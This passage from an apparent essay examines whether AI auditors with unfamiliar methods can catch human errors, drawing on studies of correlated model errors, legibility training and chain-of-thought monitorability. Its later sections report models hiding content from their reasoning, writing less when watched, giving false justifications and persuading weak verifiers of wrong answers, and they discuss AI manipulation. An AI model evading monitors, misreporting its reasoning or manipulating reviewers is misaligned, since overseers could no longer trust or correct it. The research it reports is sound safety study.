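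More capable models made more similar mistakes in two studies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its band. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend after allowing for models that shared a developer, an architecture or a similar size. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and neither study established the cause. Perhaps better models make fewer mistakes that are peculiar to one model, so their remaining errors are on the hardest questions and those where the answer key is wrong. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend.

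They also found that differences between models can help. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger model learns from those labels, including the mistakes. Across twelve pairs of models and fifteen tasks, the larger models improved from 75.1% to 82.5% on average. They improved most where their errors differed from the small model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. After training on the small model's labels, the larger model also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the small model got right but the larger one would have got wrong if trained on correct answers. A weaker auditor can apparently help a stronger one if it knows different things. But these are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model err differently without also changing its abilities.

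### Does another model family help?

An obvious way to look for different errors is to use a model from another developer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 300 claims from fact-checking organisations. In its system, some models propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor model then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing how the proposer interpreted it. The program works out a verdict from the auditor's readings, or abstains.

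The researchers kept a Qwen model as the proposer and replaced the Qwen auditor with a Gemma model of similar size. When the system reached a verdict, it was right 79% of the time with the Qwen auditor and 77% with the Gemma one. On claims that the Qwen model got wrong when judging alone, the system was wrong in 32 of 59 cases with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen one. The researchers had predicted fewer errors on these claims with the Gemma auditor. The error rate was higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

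When the models judged claims alone, error consistency was 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and the Gemma model, but only 0.52 between the larger and smaller Qwen models. The two larger models often answered that there was not enough information where the small one gave a verdict. When the small model audited the larger Qwen model and the system could overrule the larger model's verdicts, the score rose from 156 to 186 correct claims. This was the biggest gain in the study, but the small model also scored 186 alone.

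A sample of 300 claims is too small to rule out a modest benefit from changing model families, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. Still, other studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors among AI judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a different kind of judge, a decision model. On 82 of 83 questions that the decision model got wrong with confidence, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

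### Do they share people's mistakes?

Two models could make exactly the same errors and still make none that a person would make. Researchers have to compare models with people to learn whether they make the same mistakes, and the results so far are mixed.

People and language models make some of the same reasoning errors. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John might have a queen and someone else a jack, even though Sally has a king. But about 60% of people say that it does, according to figures cited by Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. They used a theory of how people make such errors to generate 383 problems, which they gave to 38 models. More capable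 models did not answer more of them correctly, but a larger share of their wrong answers were fallacies that the theory predicts people will commit (the correlation with capability was 0.36). The study compared the models with the theory's predictions, which may differ from what people would have answered on these problems.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday situations. In one, some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When stew replaced coffee in the question, fewer than 1% did. Models were also sensitive to such irrelevant details. For the model that resembled people most, accuracy across question types correlated with people's at 0.89. However, the models that outperformed people resembled them less, because they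 avoided mistakes that people often made. This is compatible with Richardson's result, since a model can make fewer errors than people while a growing share of its remaining errors are ones people also make.

People and models can also make the same kind of mistake on different problems. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They searched for short programs that reproduced each wrong answer, and succeeded for about half. Both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple, fitted only some of the examples or relied on the wrong feature. But different puzzles were hard for people and for models. Success rates on 400 puzzles had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82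 between the models. Three of the four models were the same one with different amounts of reasoning, so some of that agreement is unsurprising. A person could catch many of a model's mistakes even though both are prone to the same bias, because it causes them to make mistakes on different puzzles.

Similarly, in medicine, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that when a language model failed to list the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases. Adding one physician made even a group of several models more accurate.

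All of these comparisons use an answer key supplied by people or their methods. They can show that a model shares a common human mistake if some people have corrected it. They cannot reveal a mistake that everyone makes, because it would be in the key, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. One of Pavlíček's claims hints at this problem. It named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the attack and the prison sentences without naming the men. The human annotators accepted the evidence as sufficient, but the larger models did not. The study scored this as an error by the models, although they were arguably applying a stricter standard of evidence.

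### Does a mixed panel help?

Suppose three auditors each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of flaws. Suppose instead that 10% of flaws are invisible to all of them. If each still misses 20% overall, it misses one in nine of the visible flaws. If those misses are independent, all three miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1% of flaws, which is more than twelve times as many. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 10%.

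A test might not reveal the problem. If it contains a representative sample of flaws, each pair of auditors will have an error consistency of 0.44. But if the people who built the test could not see the invisible flaws either, it will contain flaws only from the other 90%. The auditors make independent errors on those, so their error consistency will be zero.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version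 on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 cases expected if the versions failed independently.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four of the programmers independently assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to ambiguity in the instructions, but Knight and Leveson had looked for such ambiguity and thought it caused none of the faults. They said that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory predicted, but not useless.

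Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one program, which failed 10,469 times, but the other two members of a trio could outvote it. The worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed failures that only one program had but left those that the programs shared, many of which came from computing the wrong circle around three points.

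Panels of AI judges show the same limit. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), r was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18. By the same formula, adding more such judges could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these unanimous mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none. Averaging more votes cannot remove a systematic error like this, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question.

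A panel improves most when a new member's blind spots are unrelated to the others'. Suppose we replace one of the three AI auditors with a person who also misses 20% of flaws, including 20% of those invisible to the other two. The share that all three miss falls from 10.1% to 2.2%.

However, this counts a flaw as found if any one member of the panel reports it. Someone must then sort the real flaws from the false alarms, which also increase as the panel grows. One good auditor among many is enough if people can check each report. Otherwise they may have to take a vote, which would overrule an auditor who alone sees a flaw. On the Colombian law test, at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So a panel benefits least from an auditor with a different method on the questions people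 cannot check, where they would most like its help.

### When agreement is evidence

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could use several very different approaches to AI philosophy and trust them where they converge, because their agreement would be evidence that the shared answers were correct. This evidence is weaker if the approaches would be likely to agree even when they were wrong.

Suppose two auditors each judge claims correctly 80% of the time, and both say that a claim is true. Before they judged it, the claim was as likely to be true as false. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is 94%. If each is 60% likely to be wrong when the other is wrong, the probability is 86%. If they always err together, it is 80%, the same as with one auditor.

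Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Jean Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number, which gives the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and they roughly agreed. There was no reason to expect an error in one measurement to produce the same wrong number as an error in another. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, two methods that both give the wrong answer will always agree.

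AI systems with different styles of reasoning may still have learned from much the same human writing. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and finds this reassuring because it may let them recognise, for example, that pain is bad. But it also weakens the argument from convergence, because systems that absorbed the same intuition from the same texts would probably agree about it whether or not it was true. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had started with different intuitions, or if they seldom made the same mistakes on questions whose answers can be checked.

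## Why is a verdict reached by unfamiliar reasoning harder to accept?

An auditor that seldom shares people's mistakes is well placed to catch them. It will also sometimes report a flaw that nobody else can see, and people must decide whether to believe it. According to the third premise of the dilemma, they can verify or endorse its verdict only by methods they already hold. How much this limits them depends on why the verdict is hard to accept. The auditor's argument may be too long to read, or it may use concepts they lack. They may follow every step but reject a premise. Or they may find the argument convincing but be unable to tell whether it is sound or manipulative. Explanation can help a good deal when the problem is length or missing concepts. It helps much less when people reject a premise, and it can make manipulation worse.

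### Arguments too long to read

Suppose an auditor's case against a method has a million elementary steps. At ten seconds a step and eight hours a day, a reader would need 347 working days to read it. If they misjudged only one step in 100,000, they would still misjudge about ten. A team could share the reading, but each member would have to trust the others. If the argument is a formal proof, a computer can check the steps.

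More often, reviewers concentrate on the places where mistakes usually occur. They may therefore miss the unfamiliar mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI agents, even when these would be easy to correct. Anyone who looked could have seen the revealing file name. But language models can also detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent might reveal a test to the model being tested in a way that no human reviewer would think to check.

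A reviewer with time to check only a fifth of a report might choose the parts that usually contain 80% of a human author's errors. If an AI author's errors are spread evenly, those parts will contain only 20% of them. This is compatible with the finding that physicians often name a diagnosis that a language model missed, because the physicians worked through the case themselves, whereas a reviewer starts from what the author chose to write down.

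Training can make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train an AI on human approval, the errors that remain are the ones people tend not to notice. Suppose reviewers can see 80 of the 100 errors in an agent's reports, and training removes 72 of those 80. Reviewers now find only eight errors, but the reports still contain 28, including the 20 that reviewers cannot see.

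### Training models to write checkable solutions

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model this way on grade-school maths problems. It became more accurate, but it also began to solve each problem several ways in a single answer, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where people most need to be able to check.

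To restore legibility, the researchers added a much smaller model as a verifier. In each round, they first trained the verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They then rewarded the large model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier learned from examples of both.

Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's solutions and considerably more accurate, but less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

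The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky model can most easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets people confirm the answer, even if it does not describe how the model found it. The same training could therefore make an auditor's verdicts easier to check when it reasons differently from people. But every reward in the experiment depended on knowing the right answer, which people would not know for a fault that all their methods share. The contractors who checked the solutions also already knew all the concepts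 in the grade-school maths problems. The results are evidence that training can make a long or messy argument clearer, but they do not show that it can make unfamiliar reasoning easier to follow.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) later pursued a related aim by training models to write reasoning that contains more information about what they will go on to do. The training did not specify in advance which behaviour a monitor should look for. It restored much of the reasoning's usefulness in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of unaltered models on three safety benchmarks. The monitors in these tests were automated, so the experiments don't show whether people would find the reasoning clearer.

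### Reasoning that nobody writes down

Both kinds of training assume that a model writes out its reasoning, which models need to do less and less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for monitorability, or how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

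In one test, models had to solve maths problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it had reached only about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These times estimate how long people would need, and the model may answer much faster. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that the tasks Astra completes in half of its attempts without written reasoning would probably take people 15 to 40 minutes, although one calculation gives 9.2 minutes.

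The ability to reason without written steps seems to come with general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models have more of this ability when their pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Developers want better prediction for many other reasons, so they are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible. Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without written steps. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such change at OpenAI, which lets a model think for longer before it writes each token, or fragment of text.

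Other designs move the reasoning steps entirely from language into the model's internal states. Researchers can train probes to detect particular information in those states, or try to translate the states into words. But according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), it is unclear whether these methods recover what people would have learned from written steps.

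If an auditor reasons invisibly but writes a legible explanation afterwards, people can still verify its verdict. But they lose evidence about the auditor, such as whether it settled on its conclusion before looking for reasons. Written reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence of this kind. AISI found that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up for tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less once they knew a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

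### Concepts people lack

Suppose a school gives extra tutoring to the pupils with the lowest scores on a test, and their scores then rise. An auditor objects that the scores would have risen anyway. Most readers would have found this objection baffling before Francis Galton described regression to the mean in the late nineteenth century. The auditor's reason is that the lowest scorers include many pupils who were unlucky on the day, and their luck will usually be better next time.

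Anyone can learn the idea of regression to the mean from an example. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, those who get two heads or fewer will average about 1.8 heads. On their next ten tosses they will average about five, though nothing was done to improve their results. A reader who sees this has learned a new concept using counting and probability, which they already trusted.

Bowkis and colleagues fear that an AI's reasoning will not always be so easy to teach. They suggest that the arguments for trusting a superhuman AI may rely on concepts alien to humans, or on heuristics that an AI learned by recognising patterns across vast amounts of data. Someone might learn an alien concept from well-chosen examples, as with regression to the mean. But a heuristic that combines a million weak associations may contain no concept to teach, and would be too long to read if written out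 in full.

They conclude that errors in arguments people cannot follow would be impossible to identify. This is too strong in general, because a failed prediction can reveal an error even if nobody understands the reasoning behind it. But they are worried about overconfident safety assessments, and people might discover that such an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous AI.

The best evidence that people can learn an AI's concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for patterns of activity behind sequences of moves. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another AI and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then found positions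 to illustrate each concept.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best in the world. Each first chose moves in positions illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions illustrating the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it.

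| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four improved, but by only five, three, two and one positions. There was no untaught group for comparison, and the second set of positions may have been easier than the first. The results are encouraging but a weak basis for estimating how well such teaching works.

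The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned more than which moves to copy. In one position AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. This seemed to waste a move, but it drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter of Black's king and let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why the pawn's advance helped White.

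Chess made this success easier. AlphaZero's victories had given the players good reason to take its odd moves seriously before they understood them. The players could also compare how the game would go with the bishop move and without it. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is easier to establish there than at the frontiers of science or medicine.

The study scored the grandmasters by how often they agreed with AlphaZero, so a weaker program with unusual habits might have raised their scores too, by teaching them its mistakes. Suppose an AI auditor taught people to judge ethical dilemmas by showing them examples with its verdicts. If they agreed with it more often afterwards, they might have learned a valuable moral concept or merely absorbed the auditor's bias. Chess players can test a new concept by playing games. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that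 experts can learn unfamiliar concepts, but little about how they could tell whether a concept is worth having in a field without such tests.

### Premises people reject

The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters may have fallen back on strategies they knew better. People can understand an idea without accepting it, and a reader who rejects a premise has a principled reason not to accept the conclusion.

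Suppose an auditor concludes that a hospital should not have approved a medical experiment on pigs. It argues that suffering matters equally in every species, and that if so, the experiment was wrong. A reader is 60% confident of the first premise and 90% confident of the second, but only 10% confident of the conclusion. These opinions conflict. The argument is valid, so the reader's confidence in the conclusion must be at least

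0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5

The reader could become 50% confident that the experiment was wrong. Or they could keep their confidence in the conclusion at 10% by lowering their confidence in the first premise to 20%. The argument shows that something has to change, but doesn't determine what. Explaining the steps again won't help, because the reader already accepts every step. The auditor could argue for the disputed premise, but that argument would have its own premises.

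An experiment can sometimes break this kind of deadlock. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity with forcing physicists to abandon the idea. They cite this as one of many cases in which later work corrected scientists' unreliable judgment. But nobody knows of an experiment that would measure how much a pig's suffering matters.

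### Persuasion that people cannot assess

Even when a reader understands an argument and accepts its premises, their conviction is good evidence only if the auditor would have had trouble convincing them of something false. Suppose an auditor argues for true and false claims equally often, and persuades readers of 95% of the true ones. If it also persuades them of 20% of the false ones, a claim that convinces them is 83% likely to be true. If it persuades them of 90% of the false ones, the figure is only 51%, though readers may feel just as certain.

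Kirchner and colleagues' experiment shows how a model can become persuasive without becoming accurate. In one test, they rewarded a model for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the model's compute remained vulnerable until the fourth round of training, and the test counted an attack as successful only if the model's accuracy fell below 20%. People may be vulnerable too, since contractors became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions over successive rounds, although they still judged a fairly high share correctly. This was a pilot study, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that flaws in its design may have affected the result.

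More capable models also write misleading explanations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes experiments by Anthropic in 2025 that rewarded models for following hints towards wrong answers. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints. In separate tests without that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one. Leaving out a hint is weaker evidence of a misleading explanation than inventing a justification, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

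Asking for more explanation can therefore backfire. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which the model GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's account omits the number of records and any explanation for the worse result, and the two related models may have shared blind spots. In other studies, reading a model's reasoning helped monitors catch problems. People may not respond as the AI checker did, but the result is a reason not to assume that a fuller explanation is safer.

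People could test an auditor's persuasiveness by having it argue for the opposite verdict to a second group of readers. If both groups were equally convinced, neither would have much reason to trust the verdict it had accepted. If only one group were convinced, that would be evidence for the verdict it accepted, as long as such readers are generally harder to convince of false claims. Researchers can check that assumption on questions with known answers, but it may fail on a question where the readers share an error. For example, readers who believe the gambler's fallacy would be easier to convince that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a run of reds.

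## Is there always a fact about whose method is right?

Readers who believe the gambler's fallacy are wrong about the roulette wheel, no matter how many there are or how long they reflect. The dilemma assumes that any human method could be mistaken in this way, by a standard that doesn't depend on what people think. That is doubtful for some questions. If everyone who thought carefully about medical experiments on pigs found them acceptable, it is unclear what would make those people wrong.

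A number puzzle illustrates the difference. Most people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32. If someone has written down five numbers and asked others to continue in the natural way, 32 is a good answer because people find doubling natural. But suppose someone marks points on the edge of a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, and the sequence gives the largest number of pieces this can make with one point, two points, and so on. Six points make at most 31 pieces, so the answer that feels natural is wrong, as anyone can check by drawing the lines and counting.

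An auditor that insists on 31 has found a real error if the question is about circles, but it has answered a different question if it was asked how people would naturally continue the sequence.

### Extending a concept

Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy, published in January 2026, suggests that parts of philosophy, especially ethics, may resemble the question about what comes naturally. He describes much of philosophy as working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher might analyse knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief about the time, and good reason to trust the clock, but most philosophers would say that they don't know the time. The philosopher can then revise the analysis or reject that judgment. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem, called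 out-of-distribution generalisation, when a system receives inputs unlike its training data.

Carlsmith thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend some concepts, although people still care how it is done. The way they would want may be complicated, depend on accidents of human psychology, and be something they don't understand well. For example, they might want to extend their ideas about harm to pigs in a particular way because that way is theirs. He therefore calls the philosophy he wants from AIs "human-like" instead of "correct", and says teaching it may be closer to raising someone in a culture than to teaching mathematics. He presents this as plausible and doesn't try to prove it.

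### When sharing human methods is a requirement

Suppose he is right about the pigs, and a hospital's ethics committee asks an auditor whether the committee reasoned well when it approved an experiment. The auditor gives moral intuitions no weight and reports that the committee should have refused. That may be the correct conclusion for someone who ignores intuitions, but the committee wanted to know what its own way of thinking implied, so the auditor has answered a different question. The dilemma's second premise, that an auditor with a different method can find errors of method, fails here because there is no such error to find. The committee was therefore right to want an auditor that shares its methods.

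On this view, people can still be wrong, because their present opinions may differ from those they would reach after learning more and thinking for longer. An auditor can use any method to predict what they would conclude, but it can't replace their way of reflecting with a better one. Similarly, a pollster can use any method to predict an election, but can't replace the voters' way of choosing with a better one and announce a different winner.

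Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truths are facts about our attitudes, AIs will find them more easily, because claims about what people would care about in other circumstances are verifiable. But only some of these claims can be checked. Researchers could forecast what volunteers will think after a month of study and then compare the forecast with the result, but they can't run the centuries of undisturbed thought that full reflection might need. The result of that reflection might also depend on the order in which people met the arguments.

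Carlsmith also separates an AI's capability to do the philosophy people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since an AI that is better than people at everything will be better at this too. He worries more about disposition. This makes auditors hard to test, because an auditor might give excellent answers to a committee's questions about what the committee would conclude after reflection, yet apply other standards when judging a real decision.

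### Manipulation

His main example of a concept that AIs will have to extend is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, but emotional rhetoric may or may not. Existing practice offers little guidance for an AI that can predict and control people's reactions far better than parents or advertisers can. Suppose an auditor knows that a researcher is more likely to accept criticism in the morning, with a graph, after some praise. A considerate colleague might take all of this into account. But an auditor that made a thousand such adjustments might be able to get the researcher to accept almost any verdict, and people have no settled view of when the adjustments would become manipulation.

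The auditor often couldn't ask people for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Even when it could ask, how it framed the question might determine their answer.

Manipulation would also undermine the standard. If the right method is whichever one people would endorse on reflection, an auditor could make its own method appear right by manipulating people into endorsing it. The standard has to exclude manipulated reflection, so people need some understanding of manipulation before they can apply the standard. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs systematically manipulating humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

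### Errors that can wait

He thinks most philosophical mistakes are less serious. People often get questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person, without causing disaster. Borderline cases also often matter less. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make them unsure may also give them less reason to care about it. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty might still be honest in every case that matters. And it doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or copy itself out of its developer's control.

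So Carlsmith would leave many of the hardest questions until later. Developers would first build AIs that avoid obviously dangerous behaviour and can do work that doesn't require very human-like judgment. Those AIs would then help people answer the harder questions. In an earlier interview, *On navigating serious philosophical confusion*, he similarly recommended keeping humanity's options open and putting later generations in a better position to find the answers. Questions about manipulation are harder to postpone, because the AIs that help with this research could already be manipulating the people they work with.

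Postponement works only if people can still change course. In a reply to Carlsmith, Wei Dai asks what would happen if AIs surpassed people in most areas but remained worse, or distorted, in philosophy. By then it might be too late to stop. Dai later saw one narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves might realise they are bad at philosophy and understand the strategic implications. In a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai grants that solving philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future may not be very hard, but would not rely on it. Carlsmith also accepts that some early mistakes could become permanent, for instance in decisions about settling space, so they disagree partly about how many decisions are like that.

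### If moral truths do not depend on us

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. An ancient slaveholder who believes that some people are slaves by nature might meet a slave who is a brilliant mathematician, and decide that this person's enslavement was a mistake. This reflection would remove a conflict but leave the slaveholder's principle in place. Realists say that slavery would be wrong even if the slaveholder could reflect forever without giving up that principle.

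Anti-realists can usually criticise the slaveholder too, by saying that the slaveholder has the facts wrong or would have come to disapprove of slavery after listening to slaves. The two sides differ over someone who knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and still approves of slavery. Realists think this person is mistaken, and that everyone alive today might be mistaken in the same way about something else, such as the treatment of animals. If so, training an auditor to reason as people do would preserve the mistake.

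If realists are right, there is a truth for an auditor with a different method to find, but the auditor may be further from it than people are. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian, who judges actions by duties and principles, is neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who judges them by their effect on total welfare. The two might never agree, however competent they became. If there is a moral truth, at least one of them is wrong, and we couldn't tell which from their skill.

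Bentham's Bulldog is nevertheless optimistic, partly because people already seem to know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. A reader on Forethought's site replied that this knowledge comes from physics, which rests on a great deal of evidence and doesn't treat the observer's location as special. The reader thought ethics works the same way, but gave no example of a moral principle that evidence had supported as firmly.

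The philosopher Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one more science. In The Philosopher, he points to mathematics as a discipline that is rigorous without experiments. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) infers that, if he is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. But its author thinks Dai, who holds that philosophy is different, is more likely to be right. One commenter noted that philosophy has nothing remotely like the formalisations, though imperfect, that mathematics and science have. Logic and set theory formalise mathematics, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for learning from data that favours simple explanations, formalises science.

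Developers might have to choose between telling an AI to do what is objectively good and telling it to do what people would want on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog discussed this choice with Forethought in 2026, leaning towards the first instruction and expecting the two to converge in the end. If they don't converge, the first risks directing the AI towards something that doesn't exist, while the second would perpetuate any mistake that survives everyone's reflection.

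### A method nobody can describe

Even if an auditor should use human methods, someone has to check that it does. In a 2026 conversation, Dai and Forethought discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophy is and how to do it well, before they can trust AIs to answer crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai's earlier writings explain why such trust might be hard to justify.

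*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a machine that can keep revising its answer forever. The machine has solved a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can never tell whether the current answer is the last. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both because of what one has already considered. A model might learn to imitate the evaluations from examples. Learning to propose ideas is harder because there is little training data, and nobody can observe the changes in a thinker's mind. Two philosophers who agree about a hundred arguments may respond quite differently to the next one if it gives only one of them a new idea. So an auditor could match people's present judgments and still reach conclusions that they would never have reached.

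Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI philosophy with AI-generated hands, which at the time often had six fingers or two thumbs. Dai did not expect the hands to be very hard to fix, and later noted that they had become a lot better. Anyone can recognise a bad hand, anatomy is well understood, and developers can take more photographs. Philosophy has none of these advantages, and apparent progress in it may be dangerous, because people might start to trust AIs whose philosophy has improved less than it seems.

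It may be too much to require an explicit theory of philosophy before trusting anyone to do philosophy. A tutor can't state the method, yet can usually tell when a student has learned it. But the tutor relies on the student being human. Examples can be continued in many ways, and people tend to choose the same one, as when they follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32. We don't know whether an AI would do the same. Carlsmith suggests letting AIs reflect on their ethical views in a contained setting and studying the conclusions they reach. This would provide some evidence about their dispositions, though people would still have to judge whether to endorse the results.

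### Whose human methods?

So far, the phrase "human methods" has suggested that all people share the same methods. In the reply to Carlsmith, Dai says that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree. That follows if the questions they disagree about have right answers. If they don't, two people who disagree may each be reasoning correctly by standards they would endorse on reflection, and an auditor that shares one person's methods will be a different-method auditor to the other.

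A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* imagined an AI that wrote all its philosophy in the style of Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers, who value explicit argument and clear definitions, would call this bad philosophy. But some philosophers in other traditions say the same of analytic work, or deny that it is philosophy at all. Dai's partial plan was to understand both kinds of philosophy first, probably by analytic methods, and then decide what to do. Philosophers in those other traditions might object that this plan already uses analytic methods to judge between the two.

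Dai sees two main options and finds neither acceptable. Developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or have AIs reproduce either the whole range of human traditions or some compromise among them. Compromise also has a technical difficulty. Suppose three committee members consider the earlier two-premise argument against the pig experiment.

| Member | Pigs' suffering matters equally | If so, the experiment is wrong | The experiment is wrong |
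|---|---|---|---|
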